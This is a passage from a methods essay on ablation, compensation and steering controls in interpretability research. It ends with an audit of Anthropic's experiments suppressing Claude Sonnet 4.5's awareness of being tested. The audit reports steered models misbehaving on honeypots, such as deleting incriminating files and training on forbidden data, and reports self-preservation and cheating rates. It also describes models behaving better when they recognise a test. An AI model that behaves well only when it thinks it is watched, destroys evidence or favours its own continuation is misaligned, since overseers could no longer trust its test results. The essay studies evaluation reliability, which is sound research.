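- Backup: y = x while x has its normal value. If x changes, a second component supplies u instead, so the output is always u.

Zeroing x leaves y unchanged in both networks. In the first, x has no net influence on y. In the second, y depends entirely on a signal that x normally supplies, but the network has another way to supply it.

### Backups and counterweights

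The best-known backups are attention heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing between two names, which Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). These heads take over when the main name-copying heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the intact network preferred the right name by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main heads lowered this only to 2.29, as the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

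Part of the compensation comes from heads that normally lower the answer's score. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the main heads are removed. They suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so when those heads stop promoting it, they have less to suppress. N plays this role in the example above.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, and found two kinds of compensation. In one example, after they ablated layer 18, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers that usually lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. The model compensated even though it had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts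 of a network during training and had earlier been suggested as the way networks learn to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda then ablated individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Compensation was common in later layers, but incomplete on average and very uneven. Compensation for the same head could be almost absent on one token and larger than the original effect on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by adding back a fixed percentage.

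These results don't show whether backups switch on after a failure or respond all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four models that judge statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations step by step from their original values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value. They call the position on this scale the dose, λ, which is 1 at the original activation, 0 halfway and −1 at the activation for the matching statement.

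If a later component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = a + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons, and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Slopes tended to be steeper for units that the weights connected more strongly to the main neurons.

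This is good evidence that much of the compensation in this task comes from connections that are always active, but weaker evidence for their broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth, which may favour counterweights, and the lines hold only within the normal range. In the circuit for choosing names, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. The backup heads in that circuit fit the idea of a standing contribution in one respect, since they were already adding 0.57 logits before the main heads were removed.

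### When the replacement value causes the compensation

When later components compensate for an ablation, this counts as a downstream effect if they are responding to the loss of what the ablated component normally provides, and as an artefact if they are responding to an abnormal replacement value.

Rushing and Nanda found a mechanism that can produce such artefacts. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. If an ablation shortens the vector, S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

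change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right answer has a logit of 20, and a researcher removes a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11. The 2% rescaling offsets nearly four-fifths of the head's direct effect, even though no later head or neuron has changed.

Replacing the output of one Pythia-160M head with zeros lowered S on every token examined. Using the head's mean output instead lowered S on 99% of tokens, and using its outputs from other text lowered S on 91%. This head was chosen because it showed the effect well. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though that head's direct effect was positive.

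Whether this rescaling breaks a condition depends on the target X. If X is the head's output vector, the rescaling is a legitimate consequence of setting that vector to zero. If X is the name the head carries, the edit violates M2, because the rescaling is caused by the missing length rather than the missing name.

Estimates of how much rescaling contributes to compensation vary. Rushing and Nanda calculate that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair. They don't regard it as precise. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, but they swapped the values of one or two neurons instead of deleting a whole head, which probably shortened the vector less.

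The dose scale shows how far an ordinary ablation can overshoot. For a replacement value v, the dose is:

λ = (v − midpoint) ÷ (half the gap between the two natural values)

If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of (0 − 2)/1 = −2. The researcher only wanted to remove the difference between the two statements, which is a dose of 0, but zeroing pushes the activation past its value on the false statement. If the values are 5.2 and 4.8, zeroing gives a dose of −25. Replacing the activation with its dataset average avoids this overshoot on average, but it can still produce large doses for pairs with a small gap.

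The backup heads for choosing names do not seem to be just an artefact. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the normalisation fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance. Removing other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much didn't reveal the same backups. The most useful evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who note that these heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text with no ablation, which shows them doing the same job under natural conditions.

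### The genetic redundancy test

Geneticists have a method for dealing with backups. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group of genes G₁ produces a trait. If G₁ stops working, a second group G₂, which is normally inactive, becomes active and produces the trait instead. Switching off G₁ alone therefore has no visible effect. The test has two parts:

1. Hold G₂ inactive, then switch G₁ on and off. If the trait comes and goes, G₁ is a cause of it.
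2. Hold G₁ inactive, then switch G₂ on and off. If the trait comes and goes, G₂ can produce it too.

For a network, the first part means saving the backups' outputs from an ordinary run, then removing the main component while holding the backups at those saved outputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did this with the heads that choose names. The last figure in the table is 2.29 minus the reported loss of 0.57.

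| Main heads | Backup heads | Preference for the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Normal | 2.57 |
| Removed | Free to respond | 2.29 |
| Removed | Held at their normal outputs | 1.72 |

Removing the main heads causes a drop of 0.28 logits when the backups can respond and 0.85 when they can't, so an ordinary ablation measures only a third of the effect. The larger figure may still be too low. Holding the known backups fixed added 0.57 to the drop, while holding fixed a different set of eight heads, which the method selected without using the list of known backups, added 0.90. Holding eight random heads fixed added 0.27 on average, but this varied so much between runs that it is a weak control.

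The second part removes the main heads first and then varies the backups. Unlike G₂, the backups are already active before this removal and usually contribute 0.57 logits. Holding them at their normal outputs keeps that contribution, while ablating them removes it too. The two procedures measure different effects, so a paper should report which one it used.

Holding a component fixed is itself an edit, and it can create an abnormal combination. For example, the backups in the last row of the table behave as if the main heads were still working. Researchers should hold fixed only the components they suspect of compensating, because holding every later component fixed leaves only the direct effect. A head that works by passing information to later heads would then appear to do nothing.

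The same procedure helps distinguish backups from copies. In the sentiment example, A keeps its value when the researcher flips B, so holding A fixed makes no difference and the score is 0.4 either way. If an answer stays the same after an ablation only when later components are free to change, those components are compensating. If it stays the same even when the researcher holds them at their original values, the researcher should look for a copy that the edit missed.

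## Controls, and which causal claims each fault undermines

Side effects, hidden pathways, missed copies and compensation all distort what a researcher measures, but not in the same direction. For a small edit, the measured effect is roughly:

measured effect ≈ tE + s₁E₁ + s₂E₂ + …

Here t is how far the edit moves the target concept, and E is how much the output changes per unit of that movement, including through downstream changes that the target causes. Each s is the size of a side effect on another concept, and the E next to it is that concept's effect on the output per unit.

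Suppose a researcher steers a model towards honesty and measures a score for truthful answers. The vector raises honesty by 1 unit, which adds 0.3 to the score. It also raises caution by 0.2 units, and each unit of caution adds 3:

0.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9

The researcher reports that honesty raises the score by 0.9, three times its real effect of 0.3. The other 0.6 came from caution, even though caution moved only a fifth as far as honesty. A cross-effect matrix like the one Ong and colleagues built would show the 0.2 shift in caution, but not how much that shift affects the score.

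The table shows how each fault would change the result.

| What happens | Calculation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only honesty changes | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Caution also rises by 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.2 × 3 | 0.9 |
| Caution rises by 0.2, and honesty has no effect | 0 + 0.2 × 3 | 0.6 |
| Caution falls by 0.1 | 0.3 − 0.1 × 3 | 0 |
| The edit switches on a hidden pathway worth 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 | 0.8 |
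| The edit misses a copy that carries half the effect | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Later components offset two-thirds of the effect | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |

Side effects and hidden pathways can both create, inflate or cancel an effect. But researchers tend to keep edits that give the expected answer, so in published results hidden pathways will mostly create or inflate effects. Missed copies and compensation usually hide a real effect. The formula assumes that the effects add up, but this fails when an edit is large enough to cross thresholds in later layers.

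### Four kinds of claim

Some faults undermine certain causal claims but not others. The last claim in the table is that ordinary inputs that differ in the concept get different outputs partly because of that difference.

| Claim | What can wrongly support it | What can wrongly count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This edit controls the behaviour | None of these faults, in the contexts tested | None of these faults, in the contexts tested |
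| The behaviour needs this component | An abnormal replacement value | Compensation, if the claim is about what the component normally contributes |
| Changing this component is enough to produce the behaviour | Hidden pathways | Other information in the component that cancels the effect |
| This concept mediates the behaviour on ordinary inputs | Side effects, hidden pathways | Missed copies, compensation, side effects that cancel |

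A company that only wants more truthful answers can use the 0.9 whether it comes from honesty or caution. But it has to check whether the effect holds on new prompts and what else the edit damages. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested both for seven behaviours in four models, choosing each steering strength on one set of data and then fixing it. The changes in behaviour carried over well to new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed on both behaviour and accuracy when they were allowed to lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy on each of three general benchmarks. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% passed. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

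Claims about what a behaviour needs are easy to over-interpret. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) gives the example of a radio that becomes noisier when someone removes a transistor. The radio needed the transistor for clear sound, but the transistor's function may not be to reduce noise. It is also common to conclude that a network doesn't need some information because it keeps working without a head that carries it. The network doesn't need that head, but it may still need the information if another head holds a copy.

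It can be surprisingly easy to find a component where an edit is enough to produce a behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, which probes had identified as encoding truthfulness. With ordinary steering vectors, editing these heads worked much better than editing 16 random ones. But when they optimised the edits to favour truthful answers, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also optimised edits to 24 heads individually, and five of these edits worked just as well, although probes of those five heads were not especially accurate.

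These edits control truthfulness, but they provide little evidence of where the network represents it. Hase and colleagues add that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component is necessary.

Claims of mediation need stronger evidence. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed one bit of the state in the model's activations without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which wouldn't happen if the edit only promoted one answer.

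Shih and colleagues found no such evidence for function vectors, which are steering vectors built from examples of a task. In the two models they tested, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on prompts that demonstrated the task and activations on scrambled versions of those prompts. At full length, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching the last column at every remaining layer, but when scaled down to the length of the typical difference, they produced only about 1% and 2%. The full-length vectors control the answer, but these results are poor evidence that the models normally perform the task by moving along them at that layer. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model, so the models may represent the task elsewhere.

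A mediation claim can remain uncertain even if every edit is clean. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. For a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on, they found several circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also found two algorithms that passed every swap test, each matching several sets of neurons. Passing a swap test therefore supports an explanation only against rivals that would have failed it.

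### What each control rules out

Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much a disturbance of that size changes the output by itself. For example, in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered a measure of social events in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points.

Comparison with random vectors is a weak test, though. In the honesty example, random vectors would barely change either honesty or caution, so the misleading 0.9 would easily pass.

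Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 others. Vectors of equal length can disturb a network by very different amounts, so they instead scaled each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount κ. For a vector v added at strength c, this is approximately:

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

The matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. With κ matched, 320 random directions averaged 26.5% of the original vector's effect, and none had a larger effect than the original. But among all 960 vectors, those with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the original averaged 73% of its effect. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that the original direction is the only one that works, or that it contains only one concept.

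A stricter control rebuilds the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within each pair. Four of 320 such vectors outperformed the original, so the original failed the standard that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. However, all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original, because the random swaps happened to leave much of its direction in place. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the original vector.

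Control vectors built for an unrelated concept can reveal nonspecific effects that random vectors don't. In Qwen, Shih and colleagues' vector for putting verbs into the past tense produced 54% of the reference effect, compared with 18% for a random vector of the same length and at least 61% for a vector of that length built for a different task. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish produced 82%, while none of the four comparison vectors produced more than 9%. With only a random control, both vectors would have looked specific to their tasks.

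If the researcher suspects a particular side effect, the most useful comparison is to produce that side effect alone. Suppose an edit meant to raise honesty also raises caution by 0.2, and the score rises by 0.9. If raising caution alone by 0.2 adds 0.6, honesty must account for the other 0.3. This comparison requires an edit that changes only caution.

Testing several strengths gives a dose–response curve. Halving the honesty vector would halve the contributions of both honesty and caution, giving 0.45, so a straight line doesn't separate their effects. The curve is better at revealing thresholds. If a quarter of the dose adds 0.075, half adds 0.15 and the full dose adds 0.8, then another effect began between half and full strength. The curve should include strengths that match natural differences between activations, since an effect that appears only far above them is weak evidence about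 ordinary inputs.

Steering in both directions separates effects that reverse with the vector from those of a general disturbance:

reversing part = (effect of +v − effect of −v) / 2

constant part = (effect of +v + effect of −v) / 2

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering towards social events raised the measure by about 17.1 points compared with no steering, and steering away lowered it by 24.4. The part of the effect that reverses with the sign of the vector is 20.7 points and the constant part is −3.6, so most of the effect depended on the direction of steering. For Luo and colleagues' vector, the effects were +4.23 and −3.90, so the constant part is only 0.17. This control doesn't detect ordinary side effects, because reversing the honesty vector also reverses its effect on caution.

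New contexts can separate concepts that go together in the original test. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right, and tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is what a sycophancy test usually measures. But in three of the four, it lowered that score when the user was right, so the vector seems to have encouraged disagreement more than accuracy.

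Shih and colleagues changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect still followed the old ones. New contexts may also reveal dormant changes, which had no effect in the original context.

Finally, a researcher can compare methods that have different flaws. For example, two honesty vectors might raise caution by 0.2 and 0.1 and have effects of 0.9 and 0.6. A straight line through these results gives an effect of 0.3 when caution doesn't change. Agreement between methods is much less informative when they share a flaw. A probe and a mean-difference vector built from the same prompts could both capture caution along with honesty.

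### The same problem in neuroscience

In one neuroscience study, two methods gave the same misleading result. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill, and so did stimulating the area with light. Yet rats with permanent damage to the motor cortex could still perform it 5 to 10 days later. One rat failed under the lowest dose of the drug but performed normally ten days after researchers destroyed the area. The rats had no practice in between, so relearning can't explain the recovery.

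Otchy and colleagues found a likely explanation in zebra finches, the songbirds that Hu and colleagues discuss. A brain region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Suddenly removing those signals disrupted HVC. After a permanent lesion, HVC's background activity recovered within hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. Injecting the drug outside Nif but closer to HVC didn't affect the song, so the effect of injecting it into Nif probably didn't come from leakage into HVC.

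They call Nif's role in singing "permissive", meaning that HVC needs Nif's activity to keep working but doesn't need any information that activity carries. An "instructive" region would supply information that the behaviour depends on. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation makes a similar distinction in neural networks. The register tokens that Parodi and colleagues studied seem to be permissive for classifying images, because zeroing them greatly harmed classification but replacing them with their means barely affected it.

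Jazayeri and Afraz separate off-target effects, where a tool directly changes something other than its target, from secondary effects, which the target causes. This is much the same as separating side effects from downstream effects. They also recommend keeping perturbations close to the brain's natural patterns of activity, much as someone studying a clock would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel than by pushing its atoms one by one. This recommendation applies only to the neurons under study, so their pattern may be natural but not fit the rest of the brain, just as a patched vector may not fit the other columns. Jazayeri and Afraz accept this because an experiment has to break some natural correlations.

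A null result from an unnatural perturbation may be among the least informative outcomes. In one experiment on mice, silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain didn't affect how selectively neurons responded while the animal prepared to move. Silencing both sides strongly disrupted that selectivity, apparently because each side can compensate for the other. Unnatural perturbations can also produce unnatural results. When researchers stimulated single colour-sensing cells in people's eyes, some of those people reported colours they had never seen.

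Other experiments on animals have close parallels to the faults in network edits:

- *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that silencing tissue beyond the target area can exaggerate the area's role, while sparing part of the area can hide it. Side effects and missed copies cause the same two errors.
- *Methods matter* describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Removing either one permanently causes only a temporary deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one.
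- *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* recounts an experiment in which silencing a group of memory-related cells caused previously quiet cells to become active, much like a hidden pathway.

The comparison fails in part because brain tools are imprecise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* that the effects of silencing a small region spread beyond the targeted neurons. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one site in a monkey's visual cortex destabilised the responses of neighbouring sites. A researcher editing a network can set the chosen activations exactly, but, as with the Paris patch, an edit that changes only the intended vector may still change more than the intended concept.

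Brains also recover over hours or days, but a network's weights stay fixed unless it is trained further. Compensation in a network happens within the same run, so waiting won't help distinguish a permissive component from an instructive one. Retraining the network after an ablation would be closer to a permanent lesion, but it might then learn a new way to do the task.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

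An experiment with good controls can still mislead if the researcher checks the results as they arrive and stops when they look favourable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides confidence intervals that remain valid in this situation. The researcher first specifies a score between 0 and 1 and which inputs and interventions to sample, then estimates the average score over those inputs and interventions.

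If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured average is within this distance of the true one:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, 738 tests give a margin of 0.05. To allow for repeated checking, the method divides the total risk of error, δ, among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). This widens the margins, but a version that adapts to the variance of the scores needs only a tenth to a thirtieth as many tests. Researchers can also sample likely failures more often, then reweight the results to estimate the original average.

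The guarantee applies only to the chosen inputs, interventions and score. One of the paper's experiments tested a simplified image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer, by swapping unit values between images and comparing its predictions with the original network's. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the predictions agreed 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one could make the simplified network look excellent or poor.

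The guarantee also doesn't show why an intervention worked. In GPT-2 Small, restoring a circuit of only three heads recovered an average of 96.4% of the normal preference for the right name, and the method certified that the true average was at least 95%. An intervention that produced the same recovery through a hidden pathway would get the same certificate. The score counts anything above full recovery as 1, which would hide any overshoot.

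*Certified Interventional Fidelity* states that it addresses estimation, not whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure. In the honesty example, more tests would narrow the interval around 0.9 without moving it closer to 0.3. Similarly, correcting for multiple comparisons can rule out an honesty vector that scored best among many by chance, but not one that works mainly through caution.

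## A worked audit: steering a model's awareness of being tested

Language models often recognise that a scenario is a safety test, and they rarely misbehave when they write that they are being tested. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. To find out how much this matters, developers have steered against a model's internal representations of being tested and checked whether its behaviour gets worse.

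The most detailed account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic noticed that the model mentioned being tested more often as training went on. To look for a matching internal change, its researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot of the model with the final version. On tests of misbehaviour, several latents related to fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. The researchers then assembled 14 vectors:

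- Four were latents from this comparison, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were latents found by less systematic searches, such as looking for latents that were active when the model mentioned a test. Their labels include "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".
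- Four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the last-token activations on two prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

They steered against each vector at every token position. They scaled the SAE directions to a fixed multiple of the residual stream's average length, and multiplied the contrastive vectors by a fixed coefficient, so the contrastive vectors differed in length. The card doesn't give the multiple or the coefficient. They chose the strengths by trial and error to get the largest visible effects without badly degrading the text, and they excluded garbled transcripts.

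The main test used 100 honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

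On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts.

The researchers also steered the model, at a lower strength, during 50 longer audits in which another model set up scenarios and probed its behaviour. Several vectors increased behaviour that the auditing model flagged as concerning. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

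### The target and the claim

Anthropic concludes that the model's tendency to avoid misbehaviour is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". This is a claim of mediation, meaning that the model behaves well on ordinary honeypots partly because it represents them as tests.

The 14 vectors have more than one target, though. Most of their labels concern fiction or falsehood, and only a few concern testing. A situation can be real and still be a test, like a driving test on a road with real pedestrians. If the model behaves well because it represents its answers as being graded, steering it towards treating the scenario as real might leave that representation in place.

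OpenAI describes a similar difficulty in a model's written reasoning. The model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. A researcher should therefore choose one of these concepts as X before judging whether an edit to X was clean.

### What else the vectors may carry

The "fake or suspicious content" latent had some of the strongest effects in the audits. It also raises the scores of words such as "fraud" and "suspicious". Many honeypots involve fraud, so steering against this latent could make the model less likely to recognise wrongdoing, whether or not the model represents the scenario as a test.

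One transcript counts against this explanation. With the latent suppressed, the model wrote that training a content filter on user data marked "DO NOT USE" violated the data policy, but it trained the filter on that data anyway.

The vectors may also affect caution. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, steering that model towards paranoia or a careful, analytical persona made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Steering it towards calm had the opposite effect. If the suspicious-content latent partly represents general wariness, suppressing it could make Sonnet 4.5 deliberate less before acting.

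A contrastive vector gives clearer evidence of a side effect. Its positive prompt described the assistant as "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and its negative prompt described it as "having a conversation with a user". Steering against this vector therefore pushes the model towards an ordinary chat as well as away from a test. In one honeypot, which consisted of automated instructions rather than a conversation with a user, the steered model began "I'd be happy to help with the overnight processing tasks!" and ended by deleting incriminating files. The edit may have made the model more likely to carry out whatever seemed to be requested.

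Anthropic acknowledges that this vector doesn't fit the scenario well. It also notes that the model deleted the files without reasoning about it first, which is unusual even when the unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic adds that the edit may have degraded the model's reasoning.

More generally, Anthropic can't rule out that its vectors combine awareness of tests with ethical or unethical tendencies. It considers this unlikely because the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the text that activates the latents doesn't seem to be about ethics. The agreement between vectors from two methods is further evidence against it, since the methods probably have different flaws. But the methods weren't fully independent, because the researchers found some of the latents by looking for directions similar to the contrastive vectors.

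Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more salient. If so, a loss of ethical concern would be a downstream effect of suppressing awareness, rather than a side effect of the steering vector. The reported results don't show whether this happens or the vector weakens ethical concern directly.

### Whether the activations stay normal

Steering against a latent can push its contribution below zero, which switching it off cannot do. Suppose a latent has a strength of 3 on one token and 0 on the next, and a researcher subtracts 4 times its direction from both. The contributions along that direction become −1 and −4, although the SAE never gives a latent a negative strength. Clamping the latent at zero would have changed only the first token. Bal's experiment with opposite features shows that pushing backwards along a latent's direction can activate something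 else.

This is less of a problem for the contrastive vectors, because the opposite of "fictional" is "real", which ordinary text also expresses. But they could still push activations outside the normal range if they are strong enough.

Anthropic excluded garbled text as a safeguard, but this removes only the most obvious failures. It can also inflate the measured rate of misbehaviour. If 8 out of 100 transcripts show misbehaviour and 20 of the others are garbled, excluding the garbled ones raises the rate from 8% to 10%. Exclusion doesn't explain the rise from zero, however, because it can't create misbehaviour where there was none.

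Anthropic also checked whether the latents predict behaviour without any edit. It ran each honeypot ten times on an earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among transcripts that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four latents from the training comparison predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. A weaker relationship remained when the researchers used only activations from the prompts.

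This makes it less likely that these latents affect behaviour only through a hidden pathway. But an obviously fake scenario may also involve more obvious wrongdoing, which could produce the same correlation.

### Whether awareness survives the edit

The researchers steered against one vector at a time, so awareness represented along other directions could survive. The prompt also still contains the clues that made the scenario look like a test, and the model may detect them again in later layers. The absence of misbehaviour under some vectors, and on all the financial-crime prompts, is therefore weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter there. Anthropic treats these results as a sign that the model is fairly well aligned, which is also possible.

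A drop in mentions of tests doesn't show how much awareness remains, because an edit could stop the model from writing about a test without changing how it represents the scenario. Anthropic suggests that some latents may relate to verbalising awareness and others to recognising a test.

The model's written statement that it is being tested may also affect its behaviour directly, because later tokens can depend on that statement. Across the audits, settings with fewer mentions of tests tended to have more concerning behaviour. Anthropic points out that an internal representation could be responsible for both the mentions and the behaviour, or that writing about the test could itself prevent misbehaviour.

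*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) includes a more direct check. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction that contrasts tests with real use made the model worse at telling the two apart. This is better evidence that the edit reached its target than a count of spontaneous remarks, although a general loss of ability could also have contributed. The steering also modestly reduced the model's accuracy on general tasks.

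*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method from Hua and colleagues to suppress a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. The intervention barely changed the model's rate of self-preservation bias. But only 0.8% of the model's answers contained awareness keywords before the intervention, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

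Steering the other way reduced the self-preservation rate by 16.8 percentage points, from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the keyword rate rose by only 4.4 points, to 5.2%. Therefore, most of the change in behaviour can't have come from answers that newly mentioned a test. It could have come from unspoken awareness or from something else in the vector.

### What the controls exclude

As a control, Anthropic steered against ten randomly chosen SAE latents at the same length as the other SAE vectors. This produced a smaller drop in mentions of tests and no misbehaviour on the honeypots. In the audits, the strongest effects of the awareness vectors were also clearly larger than those of random latents. This is good evidence that a disturbance of that length is not enough by itself to make the model misbehave.

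With only ten controls, though, a sizeable share of all latents could still cause misbehaviour at this strength. If a quarter of them did, a random sample of ten would include none that do about 6% of the time. The controls also don't match the four contrastive vectors, which had different lengths and came from a different method.

A closer control for those four would be contrastive vectors built from prompts about something unrelated. The UK AI Security Institute reportedly used such vectors when it repeated Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, vectors from prompt pairs about unrelated topics, such as where to place a book, changed the rate of blackmail as much as the awareness vectors did.

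This doesn't show that the same is true of Sonnet 4.5, where the random latents caused no misbehaviour on the honeypots, but it makes the missing control more important. As in Shih and colleagues' experiments with vectors for unrelated tasks, random vectors alone would not have revealed the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, matched random vectors reproduced none of the steering effects on three tasks, but the same control is still missing.

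### Newer models

Anthropic seems to have repeated the suppression test at least once. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes such a test on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

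Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. In some transcripts, the translations indicated that the model represented the scenario as a test, although it never wrote this. It behaved well in some of these cases and took unauthorised actions in others. Awareness might therefore improve behaviour in one scenario, by reminding the model of its principles, and worsen it in another, by making the consequences seem unreal, so an average over scenarios could hide both effects. Most of these transcripts came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic selected them because its monitoring had flagged them as concerning.

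For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that internal awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card barely estimates the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection seems right, because reading activations, like probing them, can't show that awareness caused the choice.

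Changing the prompt provides another kind of evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added a line to one honeypot saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's changed only from 57% to 53%. A prompt produced these activations, so they are reachable by definition. But the added line could also have a side effect, because it could work as a hint to behave well.

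### The verdict, and a better experiment

In Sonnet 4.5, steering against some of these vectors makes the model misbehave more in some tests, and steering with random latents of the same length doesn't have this effect on the honeypots. This supports the claim that some of the vectors can control behaviour, and moderately supports Anthropic's claim that awareness of being tested partly explains the model's good behaviour. The latents also become more active during training and weakly predict unedited behaviour. Both findings add some support, but neither rules out side effects of steering on suspicion, caution or eagerness to help.

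The results don't show that the model would misbehave 8–9% of the time if it took these scenarios to be real. Side effects of the steering could make that figure too high. Any remaining awareness of being tested could make it too low, so it isn't a worst case. The results do support Anthropic's claim that the steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than the unsteered Sonnet 4. The comparison may be unfair to Sonnet 4.5, since awareness of being tested could also have improved Sonnet 4's behaviour.

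The most useful addition would be to steer the model on two versions of each honeypot, with the same temptation and harm. One version would look like an obvious test, and the other would be realistic enough that the model doesn't represent it as a test. The table gives invented misbehaviour rates under two explanations of the steering effect.

| Version | Unsteered | Steered, if the vector only removes awareness | Steered, if the vector only weakens caution |
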